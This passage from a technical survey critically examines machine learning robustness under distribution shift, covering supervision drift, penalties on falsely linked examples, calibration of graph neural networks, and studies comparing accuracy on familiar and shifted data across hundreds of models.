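| Ridge regression | $R^2$ 0.356, $\rho$ 0.442 | $R^2$ 0.331, $\rho$ 0.399 | $R^2$ −0.145, $\rho$ 0.008 |
| Random forest | $R^2$ 0.374, $\rho$ 0.383 | $R^2$ 0.310, $\rho$ 0.364 | $R^2$ −0.322, $\rho$ 0.139 |
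| XGBoost (abundance only) | $R^2$ 0.377, $\rho$ 0.386 | $R^2$ 0.340, $\rho$ 0.393 | $R^2$ −0.155, $\rho$ 0.056 |

All three models kept most of their performance in the other cell line and lost it over time. Shoeibi and colleagues blame what they call supervision drift, a change between contexts $c$ and $c'$ in how the label depends on the features:

$$P(y \mid x, c) \neq P(y \mid x, c')$$

Their main evidence is the rank correlation between abundance and the label, which was $-0.468$ in HEK293FT at day 2 and $-0.282$ in K562, but $-0.001$ in HEK293FT at day 7. A model that has learned to predict a large drop for abundant transcripts loses its basis for prediction when that correlation disappears. More flexible models did not help, which suggests that the choice of model is not the problem. Two attempted fixes also failed, but they could hardly have worked. One added a feature identifying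 each example's context, but that feature never varied in training because all the training examples came from the same context.

The relation between features and label clearly changed, but it is less certain that the biology changed it, because the label is day 7 minus day 2 and so includes the day 2 features. Suppose a transcript's abundance is $u$ at day 7 and $u + e$ at day 2, where $e$ is variation unrelated to $u$. The label is then $-e$. If $e$ accounts for 22% of the variance at day 2, the label has a correlation of $-0.47$ with abundance at day 2 and zero with abundance at day 7. A linear model trained on day 2 would have an $R^2$ of 0.22 at day 2 and $-0.17$ at day 7. These figures are fairly close to the reported ones and require no biological effect.

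The sequencing method is a plausible source of $e$. According to the dataset titles, the laboratory sequenced messenger RNA at day 2 in both cell lines, and total RNA at day 7. These methods capture different mixtures of transcripts. A difference between them would appear in both day 2 datasets but not at day 7, so it could also explain why the models transferred across cell lines.

Shoeibi and colleagues argue that leakage from the label would have inflated the temporal scores. But the overlap with day 2 would inflate the day 2 test scores, and the temporal test would still fail. They also repeated the experiment with a stricter label, built from transcripts not used in the evaluation. Ridge regression's $R^2$ fell to 0.051 within the domain, $-0.227$ across cell lines and 0.006 across time. They see the same pattern here, but transfer was now worse across cell lines than across time, so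 the contrast between the two no longer held. They give no uncertainty intervals and present the work as a single case study. They also acknowledge that the proxy may no longer have reflected the perturbation's effect by day 7. Sequencing both days with the same method and computing the label from separate samples would help distinguish these explanations.

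## Experiments with wrong structural information

Developers who have few labels often know which examples belong together. For example, a hospital's records show which photographs are of the same lesion, and those photographs should have similar representations even if nobody has diagnosed the lesion. But the records contain mistakes. If two patients share a name, the hospital may link a photograph of one patient's mole to a photograph of the other's melanoma, and training will then make their representations more similar.

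### A penalty on differences between linked examples

The simplest way to use such links is to add a penalty to the training loss. Let $S$ be the list of linked pairs, $z_i$ the representation of example $i$, and $w_{ij}$ a positive weight for how much the developer trusts a link. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in S} w_{ij}\,\|z_i - z_j\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty needs no labels, so it can use all 10,000 lesion photographs when only 500 have a diagnosis. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) applies the same penalty to a model's outputs and recommends it for this situation. The finished model works on one input at a time, so the developer can discard the links after training.

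On its own, the penalty has a useless solution. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if both examples in every linked pair have the same representation. If photograph 1 is linked to 2, and 2 to 3, a zero penalty requires all three to have the same representation. Yang proves that the penalty is zero exactly when all examples in each connected group share a single representation, so even one false link between two groups means that both must have the same representation for the penalty to be zero.

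Only the task loss prevents this collapse. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) avoids a similar problem by considering only representations that predict nearly as well as possible, which rules out constant ones. With very few labels, the task loss may be too weak to prevent collapse, and *Analysis and algorithms for $\ell_p$-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) reports that the squared penalty becomes degenerate in this case.

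A false link can do damage long before it affects accuracy. Suppose each representation is a single number, and three photographs have target values 0 (mole), 0 (mole) and 4 (melanoma). A true link joins the first two and a false link joins the last two. With squared error and the penalty both given weight 1, training minimises

$$z_1^2 + z_2^2 + (z_3-4)^2 + (z_1-z_2)^2 + (z_2-z_3)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2z_1 = z_2$, $3z_2 = z_1 + z_3$ and $2z_3 = 4 + z_2$, so the solution is 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A threshold at 2 still classifies all three photographs correctly, but the smallest distance to it has fallen from 2 to 0.5, so noise that moves a representation by 0.6 can now cause an error. The false link causes this drop, since with the true link alone the solution would be 0, 0 and 4.

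As $\lambda$ increases, the third value falls, and it drops below the threshold once $\lambda$ exceeds $1+\sqrt{2}$ (about 2.41). Until then, accuracy stays at 100%. A new head could always separate the melanoma by moving the threshold, because the order of the three values never changes. However, the gap between the last two values shrinks from 1.5 at $\lambda = 1$ to 0.25 at $\lambda = 10$.

Missing labels make the false link more harmful. If nobody has diagnosed the second photograph, the term $z_2^2$ disappears and the solution at $\lambda = 1$ becomes 1, 2 and 3, which puts the second photograph exactly on the threshold. With only the true link, its value would be 0, which is correct.

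### Yang's objective and measures

Yang's preprint of January 2026 aims at representations that remain reliable when the structural information is partly wrong. Instead of a single vector, the encoder gives each input a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, where the covariance describes how uncertain the representation is. The proposed training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\{\mu_i\}) + \frac{\lambda_u}{n}\sum_{i} \phi(\Sigma_i) + \lambda_s \sum_{(i,j)\in S} w_{ij}\Big(\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 + \psi(\Sigma_i,\Sigma_j)\Big)$$

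The first term is the ordinary loss, applied to the means. In the second, $\phi$ measures uncertainty, for example by adding up the variances. The third adds $\psi$ to the link penalty, which penalises linked examples whose uncertainties are incompatible.

This objective does not reward accurate uncertainty estimates. The task loss ignores the covariances, $\phi$ falls as they shrink, and any sensible $\psi$ is zero when they are equal. An encoder could therefore lower the objective by outputting near-zero covariances for every input, however wrong its means are. Cross-entropy avoids this problem for ordinary predictions by heavily penalizing confident errors, and Yang's covariances would need a similar penalty.

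Yang measures reliability in three ways. Stability is the average distance that input noise moves the mean $\mu_i$, a measure familiar from the perturbation experiments. The other two use a reference representation $z_i^*$, the true structure $S^*$ and a corrupted structure $S'$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{region coverage} &= \Pr\big[(z_i^*-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(z_i^*-\mu_i) \le \chi^2_{d,\alpha}\big] \\
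\text{structural robustness} &= \mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_i(S^*) - \mu_i(S')\|
\end{aligned}$$

Stability and structural robustness are distances, so zero is the best score. Region coverage should equal $\alpha$, the chosen confidence level, because $\chi^2_{d,\alpha}$ is the cutoff that includes a share $\alpha$ of a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. Yang proves that region coverage is exactly $\alpha$ if the reference follows the normal distribution the encoder gives. This is true almost by definition, and it does not show whether an encoder gives the right distribution.

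An encoder that ignores the structural information gets a perfect score for structural robustness, because changing the links has no effect on it. In the three-photograph example, adding the false link moves the values of an encoder trained with the penalty by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so it scores 1.0 even though none of its answers change. Like stability, the score depends on the scale of the representations.

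With 20% corruption, the encoder that used structure scored about 0.85 and the baseline scored close to zero. Yang treats a positive score as a good result, as evidence that the representations are grounded in the structure. The score does show that the encoder uses the links, but then it can't also measure robustness, at least without a separate check of whether the predictions got worse.

### Yang's synthetic experiment

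The test data are artificial. Yang draws a true vector $z_i^*$ from one of several clusters and uses the cluster as the label. The vector's coordinates form groups, and they are correlated within each group and between groups linked in a graph. A fixed random two-layer network turns the vector into an input, to which Yang adds noise.

Yang corrupts the graph by removing each true link with probability $p$ and adding each absent link with the same probability. Ten groups have 45 possible links. If 10 of them are real, $p = 0.2$ leaves 8 true links and adds 7 false ones on average, so nearly half the links in the corrupted graph are false. At $p = 0.5$, the corrupted graph would contain no information about the original.

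The encoder is far simpler than the proposed framework. Yang fits a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) and multiplies its output by a matrix that smooths across linked groups of coordinates within a representation. The penalty in the combined objective instead links different examples. The experiment never trains an encoder with that objective, so it can't show whether the objective works.

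Yang compares four variants, each with the same kind of linear classifier on top.

| Variant | Smoothing with the graph | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No |
| Uncertainty only | No | Yes |
| Structure only | Yes | No |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

All four variants had similar accuracy, near 1.0 without any shift and about 0.78 to 0.81 under the strongest input noise. Much of this similarity follows from the design. The covariance is used only at evaluation, so the baseline and the uncertainty-only variant train the same classifier on the same representations, and the other two variants likewise match each other. Smoothing may also change little, because a linear head can undo it if the smoothing matrix is invertible. Calibration error grew with noise and corruption in all four variants.

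According to Yang, the benefit appears in selective prediction. With moderate noise and the correct graph, just under 4% of the uncertainty-only variant's answers were wrong when it answered every input, and about 1% were wrong when it answered only the 10% it was most certain about. On 1,000 inputs, that would mean about one error in 100 answers, compared with about four if the 100 were chosen at random. This is a small gain for leaving 900 inputs unanswered, and with so few errors, some of it could be chance.

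It is also unclear how the model ranked its inputs. Yang says that the uncertainty score comes from $\Sigma_i$, but describes this covariance as a single estimate shared by all inputs. A score computed only from a shared covariance would be the same for every input, so it could not rank them. The score might have combined the covariance with each representation's distance from the centre of the data, which does vary, but Yang does not mention this. Yang's proof that errors become rarer as the model answers fewer inputs does not show how the inputs were ranked, because it assumes that the score ranks them by their true risk.

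Contrary to what Yang writes, the baseline and the structure-only variant can abstain, because both end in a softmax whose confidence can serve as the score. The experiment would have to show that the covariance finds errors better than this confidence does. The results also include no measurements of region coverage, although Yang claims in the conclusion that the uncertainty can be calibrated in that sense.

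One result does favour structure. Under the strongest noise and 40% corruption, the full model made slightly fewer errors than the uncertainty-only variant when both answered everything. Yang suggests that structural constraints can help even when partly wrong. But smoothing can average out noise whichever groups it connects, so the full model needs to be compared with one that uses a random graph.

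### Real structure against random structure

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, compared 15 biomedical models with versions built on random structure. The original models group genes by biological pathway, a set of genes known to work together, and connect each gene only to the parts of the network that represent its pathways. Caranzano and colleagues replaced the pathways with random groups, kept the number of connections the same, and ran each version 20 times. The random version was significantly better for three models, and there was no significant difference for the other twelve.

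The pathways did not make the models easier to interpret either. When one model, DeepKEGG, used real pathways, 21 of its 100 most important features were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 when it used random ones. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that the benefit usually credited to biological knowledge may come from having fewer connections, which limits overfitting. They also raise the possibility that the pathway databases are too noisy or incomplete to help.

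Graphs of interactions between genes fared no better in a study of cancer subtypes. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) tested two recent models that use such graphs. One model's developers had reported that it was 5.6 percentage points more accurate on breast cancer than a network without the graph. Logistic regression, which ignores the graph, did at least as well as both models. Heavily altering or removing the graph hardly changed the two models' performance.

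That last result probably arose because the models made little use of the graph, not because they are robust to wrong structure. Coşkun and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which the graph was clearly informative, and there the graph models did benefit from it. The models tolerated a few random errors better than systematic ones, such as moving some genes from their own cluster into a different one. Early results also suggested that false links did more harm than missing links, as in the three-photograph example, where removing the true link from an otherwise correct graph changes nothing.

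Real structure matters in some tasks. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) gave language-model representations a graph of the grammatical relations between words, and performance consistently fell when random graphs replaced it. Coşkun and colleagues describe a similar result for EMOGI, a model that identifies cancer genes from a protein network. Its performance dropped substantially when its developers rewired the network without changing how many links each protein had.

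### Links that change after training

A graph neural network (GNN) uses the links between examples during prediction as well as training. Each example is a node in the graph, and each layer of the network combines a node's representation with those of its neighbours. A wrong link can therefore cause a wrong prediction even if the network was trained on a graph with no wrong links.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve methods, including several recent graph foundation models, which are trained on many graphs for reuse elsewhere. The table shows the accuracy lost by four of the methods, in percentage points averaged over four datasets, when Guo and colleagues either added strong noise to the node features or deleted half of the links.

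| Method | Loss from noisy features | Loss from deleted links |
|---|---|---|
| Node2vec (uses only links) | Not applicable | 9.8 |
| GAT (supervised GNN) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| UniGraph2 (foundation model) | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| OFA (foundation model) | 12.0 | 5.9 |

UniGraph2 was robust to missing links but not to noisy features, so testing one fault would not have predicted the result for the other. The older GAT was fairly stable under both. But deleting links tests only the effect of missing information, and Guo and colleagues did not measure calibration.

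Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out what false links do to confidence in a simple case. There are two equally common classes, each node averages the features of its neighbours, and a linear head calibrated on the training graph makes the prediction. Let $h$ be the share of links that join nodes of the same class, with $h_s$ for the training graph and $h_t$ for the new one, and let $\rho$ measure how well the features separate the classes. If the head's score for its answer is $t$, then

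$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(t), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\big(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\big)}{(2h_s-1)\,\big(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\big)}$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The model is calibrated when $\kappa = 1$ and overconfident when $\kappa$ is smaller. The reason is that neighbours from the other class partly cancel the signal, while the head goes on treating the average as if it were as informative as before.

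Suppose 80% of the links in the training graph join nodes of the same class, and $\rho = 1$. A random link joins nodes of the same class half the time, so replacing a third of the links with random ones lowers $h$ to 0.7, and replacing two thirds lowers it to 0.6.

| Same-class links in the new graph | $\kappa$ | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.61 | 97% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 90% |
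| 70% | 0.59 | 79% |
| 60% | 0.28 | 65% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

In Bahi's simulations with these settings, calibration error rose from 0.004 to as much as 0.25 as the new graph became less like the training graph. The formula assumes that nodes have as many neighbours as before. If half of the links disappear at random, the same derivation gives $\kappa = 0.5$, and answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 75% of the time. Missing links can also cause overconfidence, because an average over fewer neighbours is noisier.

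Bahi then rewired the links of five real graphs. Rewiring 75% of the links raised calibration error on one graph, Minesweeper, from 0.07 to 0.14. Two other graphs were hardly affected. Most of their nodes belong to one class, so even random links usually join nodes of the same class. For instance, if 90% of nodes were in one class, 82% of random links would join nodes of the same class.

A single temperature brought the calibration error down to 0.03 or less on all five rewired graphs, but finding it requires labels from the new graph. Bahi also tried to set the temperature without labels, by estimating the model's accuracy from its confidence and from how much its predictions changed under small perturbations. In a test with noisy features, this method estimated the accuracy on a graph of Amazon ratings at 81% when it was 38%. The resulting temperature raised the calibration error from 0.085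 to 0.432.

When a model predicts a range instead of a class, developers can measure how often the range contains the correct value. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested this on artificial random graphs with missing links. The proposed method's ranges contained the correct value 84% to 91% of the time.

### Unfamiliar parts of a correct graph

Even if every link in a graph is correct, a model may have learned from an unrepresentative part of it. A company that labels the users of a social network might start with the most influential ones, or follow friendships outward from one person. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) imitated such choices on eight real graphs of citations, co-authors and products. They ranked all nodes by a structural property,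 trained on part of the first half, and tested on the rest of that half and on the last 40% of the ranking.

They also checked whether the model's uncertainty was higher in the unfamiliar part. The detection score below is the probability that a random node from the unfamiliar part gets a higher uncertainty than a random one from the familiar part, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training nodes | Average fall in accuracy | Largest fall | Detection score |
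|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 4.4% | 10.0% | 0.81 |
| Closest to one starting node | 13.6% | 30.9% | 0.86 |
| In the densest neighbourhoods | 5.5% | 17.1% | 0.52 |

Moving from popular to unpopular nodes reduced accuracy less than moving from dense to sparse neighbourhoods, but only the change in popularity made the model noticeably less certain. On a graph of computer products, the change in density lowered accuracy by 7.9% with a detection score of 0.44, so the model was typically more certain about the nodes on which it did worse. Bazhenov and colleagues measure density by how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, which forms triangles, and they point out that standard GNNs cannot count triangles.

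Making the representations more robust to a shift in node popularity also made that shift harder to detect. Bazhenov and colleagues changed the network so that a node's own features depended less on its neighbours. When they trained it on popular nodes, its accuracy on unpopular ones improved on five of seven graphs and fell on none, but its detection score worsened on all seven. A representation that makes both kinds of node look alike helps one head classify both, but it also removes the evidence of the shift. After a change in density, however, the detection score improved on four graphs and fell on three.

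Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, were among the best ways to detect these shifts. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) repeated the density test on two newer datasets. Accuracy fell again, but an ensemble of five models gave hardly better uncertainty estimates than a single model. Both results may hold, because the older study judged uncertainty by whether it revealed the shift, while the newer one judged it by how much probability the model gave to the right answers.

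### Finding false links when labels are incomplete

Errors in links and labels can also occur together. In *EDN* (2025), a standard GNN was less accurate when the errors in its training labels depended on the links between nodes than when the errors were independent. Errors that follow the links don't tend to cancel out among a node's neighbours the way independent errors do.

Some methods create the links themselves. *PRISM* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole graphs whose labels are sets of candidates. During training, it links graphs with similar substructures and overall patterns, then passes label information along these links while keeping each graph's label within its candidate set. It outperformed earlier methods at several levels of label noise. Errors can still reinforce themselves, because the links depend on representations learned from ambiguous labels, and a false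 link can make a wrong candidate look better supported.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* suggests that wrong structure can be recognised by the loss of accuracy it causes, since a model can satisfy a true constraint without predicting any worse. In the three-photograph example, forcing the first two values to be equal adds no error, because both targets are 0. Forcing the last two to be equal sets both to 2 and raises the squared error from 0 to 8, which shows that the link is false. But this test works only because the second photograph has a label. Without that label, the values 0, 0 and 4 satisfy the true link and the values 0, 4 and 4 satisfy the false one, both with zero error.

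## Comparisons of trained models on shifted data

A developer with several trained classifiers usually picks the one with the highest test accuracy. For use in a new hospital, this makes sense only if the model that does best on familiar data (new examples from the same source as the training data) also does best there. The ruler example showed that it may not. To find out how often the same model does best on both in practice, researchers have scored hundreds of models on familiar and shifted data.

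### When the test score predicts accuracy elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, and stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On many datasets, the models then lay close to a straight line:

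$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, models with 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy on familiar data would have about 63%, 78% and 87% on shifted data. Every model loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. The table shows the $R^2$ of the fitted line for some of the comparisons.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
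|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a new collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

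Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, or on more data, moved it along the line. Earlier theory had not predicted this regularity. It only showed that the difference between a model's accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data can be no larger than a measure of the distance between the datasets. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data could have anything from 60% to 100% on the shifted data.

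One explanation, which Teney and colleagues attribute to Mania and Sra, is that the shifts are mild and a weaker model seldom gets an example right when a stronger one gets it wrong. In the extreme case, the stronger model is right on every photograph the weaker one gets right, so changing how often each kind of photograph occurs can't put the weaker model ahead. The two heads in the ruler example violate this condition, because when they disagree on a photograph, the head whose feature the labels follow is right and the other is wrong.

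A line with a high $R^2$ across all models may also separate poor models from good ones very well but be little help in choosing among the few good ones on a developer's shortlist. If the line's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.07, the $R^2$ is 0.98. If the predictions for the shortlist have a standard deviation of only 0.05, or about 1.5 percentage points at 78% accuracy, the same scatter gives an $R^2$ of 0.34.

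### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no such line on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. The variation remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. They attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced but did not remove the variation.

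The relation can even reverse. Suppose the irregular border gives the right diagnosis for 85% of lesions everywhere, while the ruler gives it for 95% of lesions at the first hospital and 20% at the second. A classifier that follows the ruler on a random share $r$ of photographs, and the border on the rest, has an accuracy of

$$85\% + 10r \text{ points at the first hospital}, \qquad 85\% - 65r \text{ points at the second.}$$

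Each point of accuracy that it gains at the first hospital costs it 6.5 points at the second.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze the encoders, and trained 1,000 new linear heads with different seeds for one to ten passes through the data. For most encoders, heads that trained for longer became slightly more accurate on the familiar hospitals and less accurate on the new one. They also trained another 24,000 heads in sets of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same parts of the representation. The pattern was much clearer among these heads, with accuracy at the new hospital first rising with accuracy at the familiar hospitals and then falling.

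An earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues, across many datasets and architectures, had found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced that result with their own data by keeping only the heads with ten passes of ordinary training and plotting all ten encoders together. The downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, so the correlation depended on which models they included. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

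Stopping training when accuracy on familiar data peaks is therefore sometimes a mistake. However, the ordinary heads covered only a narrow range of familiar accuracy, and the trend was hard to see for some encoders. Teney and colleagues show that reversals happen on real data, but they do not establish how often a developer would face a large one.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when networks memorise wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on shifted data. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. When the labels were clean, networks that were more accurate on familiar data also did better on shifted data. When label noise had a probability of 0.5 and the networks fitted every training label, this relation turned negative. It stayed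 positive, though weaker, for networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

To memorise a wrong label, a network must find something that distinguishes the example from similar ones with correct labels, and irrelevant details will do. Sanyal and colleagues analyse the effect for a linear classifier that uses $k$ irrelevant features. The size of each of their weights lies between $\tau$ and $M$. A shift moves the irrelevant features independently, with random variation $\sigma$ and an average push of $\gamma$ against the classifier's positive answers. If no positive input has a score above $C$, and $C \le \tau\gamma k$, then the shift reverses each positive answer with a probability of at least

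$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With weights of 0.1, an average push of 0.5, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$, the bound is zero for 20 irrelevant features, 89% for 50, and over 99.9% for 100. Many small pushes add up, as in the attack on the 900 weak features. More data can make matters worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the linear experiments, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

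### Benchmarks on which shortcuts pay

If a shortcut works in both the training data and the shifted test data, using it raises a model's test accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts. They show that when these conditions hold, the usual positive relation between accuracy on unshifted and shifted test data disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show this relation, so they consider those datasets poor tests of robustness to shortcuts.

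Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to use chest tubes as a clue to a collapsed lung in lung images. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had a tube because doctors insert one after the diagnosis. A second test set in which treated patients are just as common would reward the same clue. The researchers recommend that developers prefer benchmarks where higher accuracy on the original data does not go with higher accuracy on the shifted data.

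This is good advice for testing whether a method avoids shortcuts, but it would be a poor way to find out how common harmful shortcuts are. If we discard the benchmarks where accuracy carries over, the remaining ones will mostly be those where it doesn't. A hospital whose photographs differ only mildly from the training data may reasonably expect the more accurate model to remain better. When the points don't fall on a line, that alone doesn't prove shortcuts are the cause, since a small test set or large random differences between training runs would also scatter them.

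Even when the relation is positive overall, it may reverse in a subset of the shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a gradient-based search to find such subsets in widely used benchmarks. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the shifted test set.

The size of these subsets is less surprising than it sounds, because with just two models a search can nearly always find a large subset that reverses their order. Suppose models A and B are both right on 840 of 1,000 photographs and both wrong on 60. Only A is right on another 60, and only B on the remaining 40. A's accuracy is then 90% and B's is 88%. If the 60 photographs that only A gets right are removed, B is right on 880 of the remaining 940 and A on 840. Reversing the trend across many models at once is harder. The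 more useful finding is that the photographs in these subsets had something recognisable in common, because a hospital could then check whether it expects many patients of that kind.

### Five properties of 500 models

Because a hospital might care about more than accuracy on shifted data, Corso and colleagues measured five properties of 521 models, including 287 they had trained themselves. The models covered three tasks: naming animal species in iWildCam, identifying land use in FMoW, and detecting tumours in Camelyon17. They scored each property from zero to one.

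| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Familiar accuracy | Share of correct answers |
| Robustness to shift | Shifted accuracy divided by familiar accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack divided by familiar accuracy |
| Calibration | One minus twice the ECE, averaged over familiar and shifted data |
| Detection of foreign inputs | Probability that a foreign image looks more anomalous than a familiar one, averaged over four detection rules |

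Two of the shifts were real, such as a new hospital, and the third was a mild artificial corruption. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 3 steps on a scale of 255. The foreign inputs included images from the other tasks and pure noise.

To test whether the properties are correlated, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training approach and subtracted each group's average from its members' scores. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in one property explained by another. The values below are for accuracy paired with each of the other properties, and for one other pair.

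| Pair of properties | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness to shift | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and detection of foreign inputs | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Robustness to shift and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Corso and colleagues conclude that the properties are nearly independent, and connect this to underspecification. However, the 500 models are not all independent observations, because the 234 that they downloaded came in batches of three to ten models that differed only in their random seeds.

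The value of 0.03 on FMoW can be consistent with the 0.984 that Miller and colleagues found on the same kind of satellite images. Their figure describes how well familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, whereas the 0.03 describes how well accuracy predicts the robustness score, which is the share of its accuracy a model keeps. If every model's shifted accuracy were exactly 80% of its familiar accuracy, the two accuracies would be perfectly correlated, but every model would have a robustness score of 0.8 regardless of its accuracy.

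Some training methods improved several properties at once. Combining the outputs of up to five models improved every property except the detection of foreign inputs, and raised the average of the five scores by 0.12. Fine-tuning large pretrained models and augmenting the training images each raised the average by about 0.08. Adversarial training was the only method that consistently and substantially improved adversarial robustness, but on iWildCam it always reduced accuracy and robustness to shift. Methods meant to improve robustness to shift by making models perform equally well across known subgroups did not do so consistently.

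These gains compare the best model in each group with the best ordinary model. A group with more models has more chances to produce a high score by luck, so the gains may be somewhat too large. Corso and colleagues point out that a disappointing result may equally reflect poor settings, because they chose many settings at random.

### How an average conceals a failure

Corso and colleagues average the five scores with equal weights, which can hide a low score on one of them. A model with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 gets 0.84, the same as a model that scores 0.84 on all five. If the 0.2 is for calibration, the model's average calibration error is 0.4. If it is for adversarial robustness, an attacker can remove 80% of the model's accuracy.

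The ratios in the scores also allow a classifier that ignores the image to get a high average. For example, a tumour classifier might label every image "tumour" with a confidence of 0.5, on test sets where half of the images show tumours. Its accuracy is 0.5, and no shift or attack lowers it, so both robustness scores are 1. Its calibration is perfect, and its detection of foreign inputs is at chance, 0.5. The average of its scores is 0.8.

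Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the average loses detail, and say that the application should determine the weights. But the total can hide a low score even when that property has a large weight. In the example with one score of 0.2, giving that property a weight of $w$ makes the total $1 - 0.8w$, which stays above 0.5 until the weight reaches 0.625. A separate minimum for each property would reject the model regardless of the weights. Corso and colleagues set no such minimums, because what is acceptable depends on the use. Fewer than one failure in a billion hours may be required in aviation, while far higher failure rates are acceptable in some medical settings.

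### A larger comparison of image models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 publicly available image models on nine qualities, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration and how evenly a model performs across classes. Unlike Corso and colleagues, they found that most of these qualities improve together. More accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks and changes of domain, and to rely less on a photograph's background.

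Calibration was the main exception. It correlated statistically significantly with only three of the other qualities, and accuracy was not one of them. Hesse and colleagues mention a negative relation between accuracy and calibration error, but it is not among the significant correlations they list, so it could be due to chance.

The two studies' results differ partly because Hesse and colleagues pooled all the models, while Corso and colleagues removed the average differences between training approaches. For example, if ordinary models averaged 70% accuracy and a robustness of 0.6, and models with extensive pretraining averaged 80% and 0.8, the two properties would rise together across all the models even if they were unrelated within each group. The pooled correlation is useful to someone choosing a model to download, but it doesn't mean that a developer who raises accuracy by some other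 means will also get a more robust model.

Comparing matched models is more informative for that purpose. Each row below compares a set of models with ordinary supervised models of the same or similar architecture. The first number is the average for the ordinary models, and the second is for the alternative models. Both robustness columns are relative to accuracy on unaltered images.

| Alternative to ordinary training | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Robustness to new domains | Calibration error |
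|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Self-supervised encoder, new head only | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Self-supervised encoder, all layers fine-tuned | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Vision-language model | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

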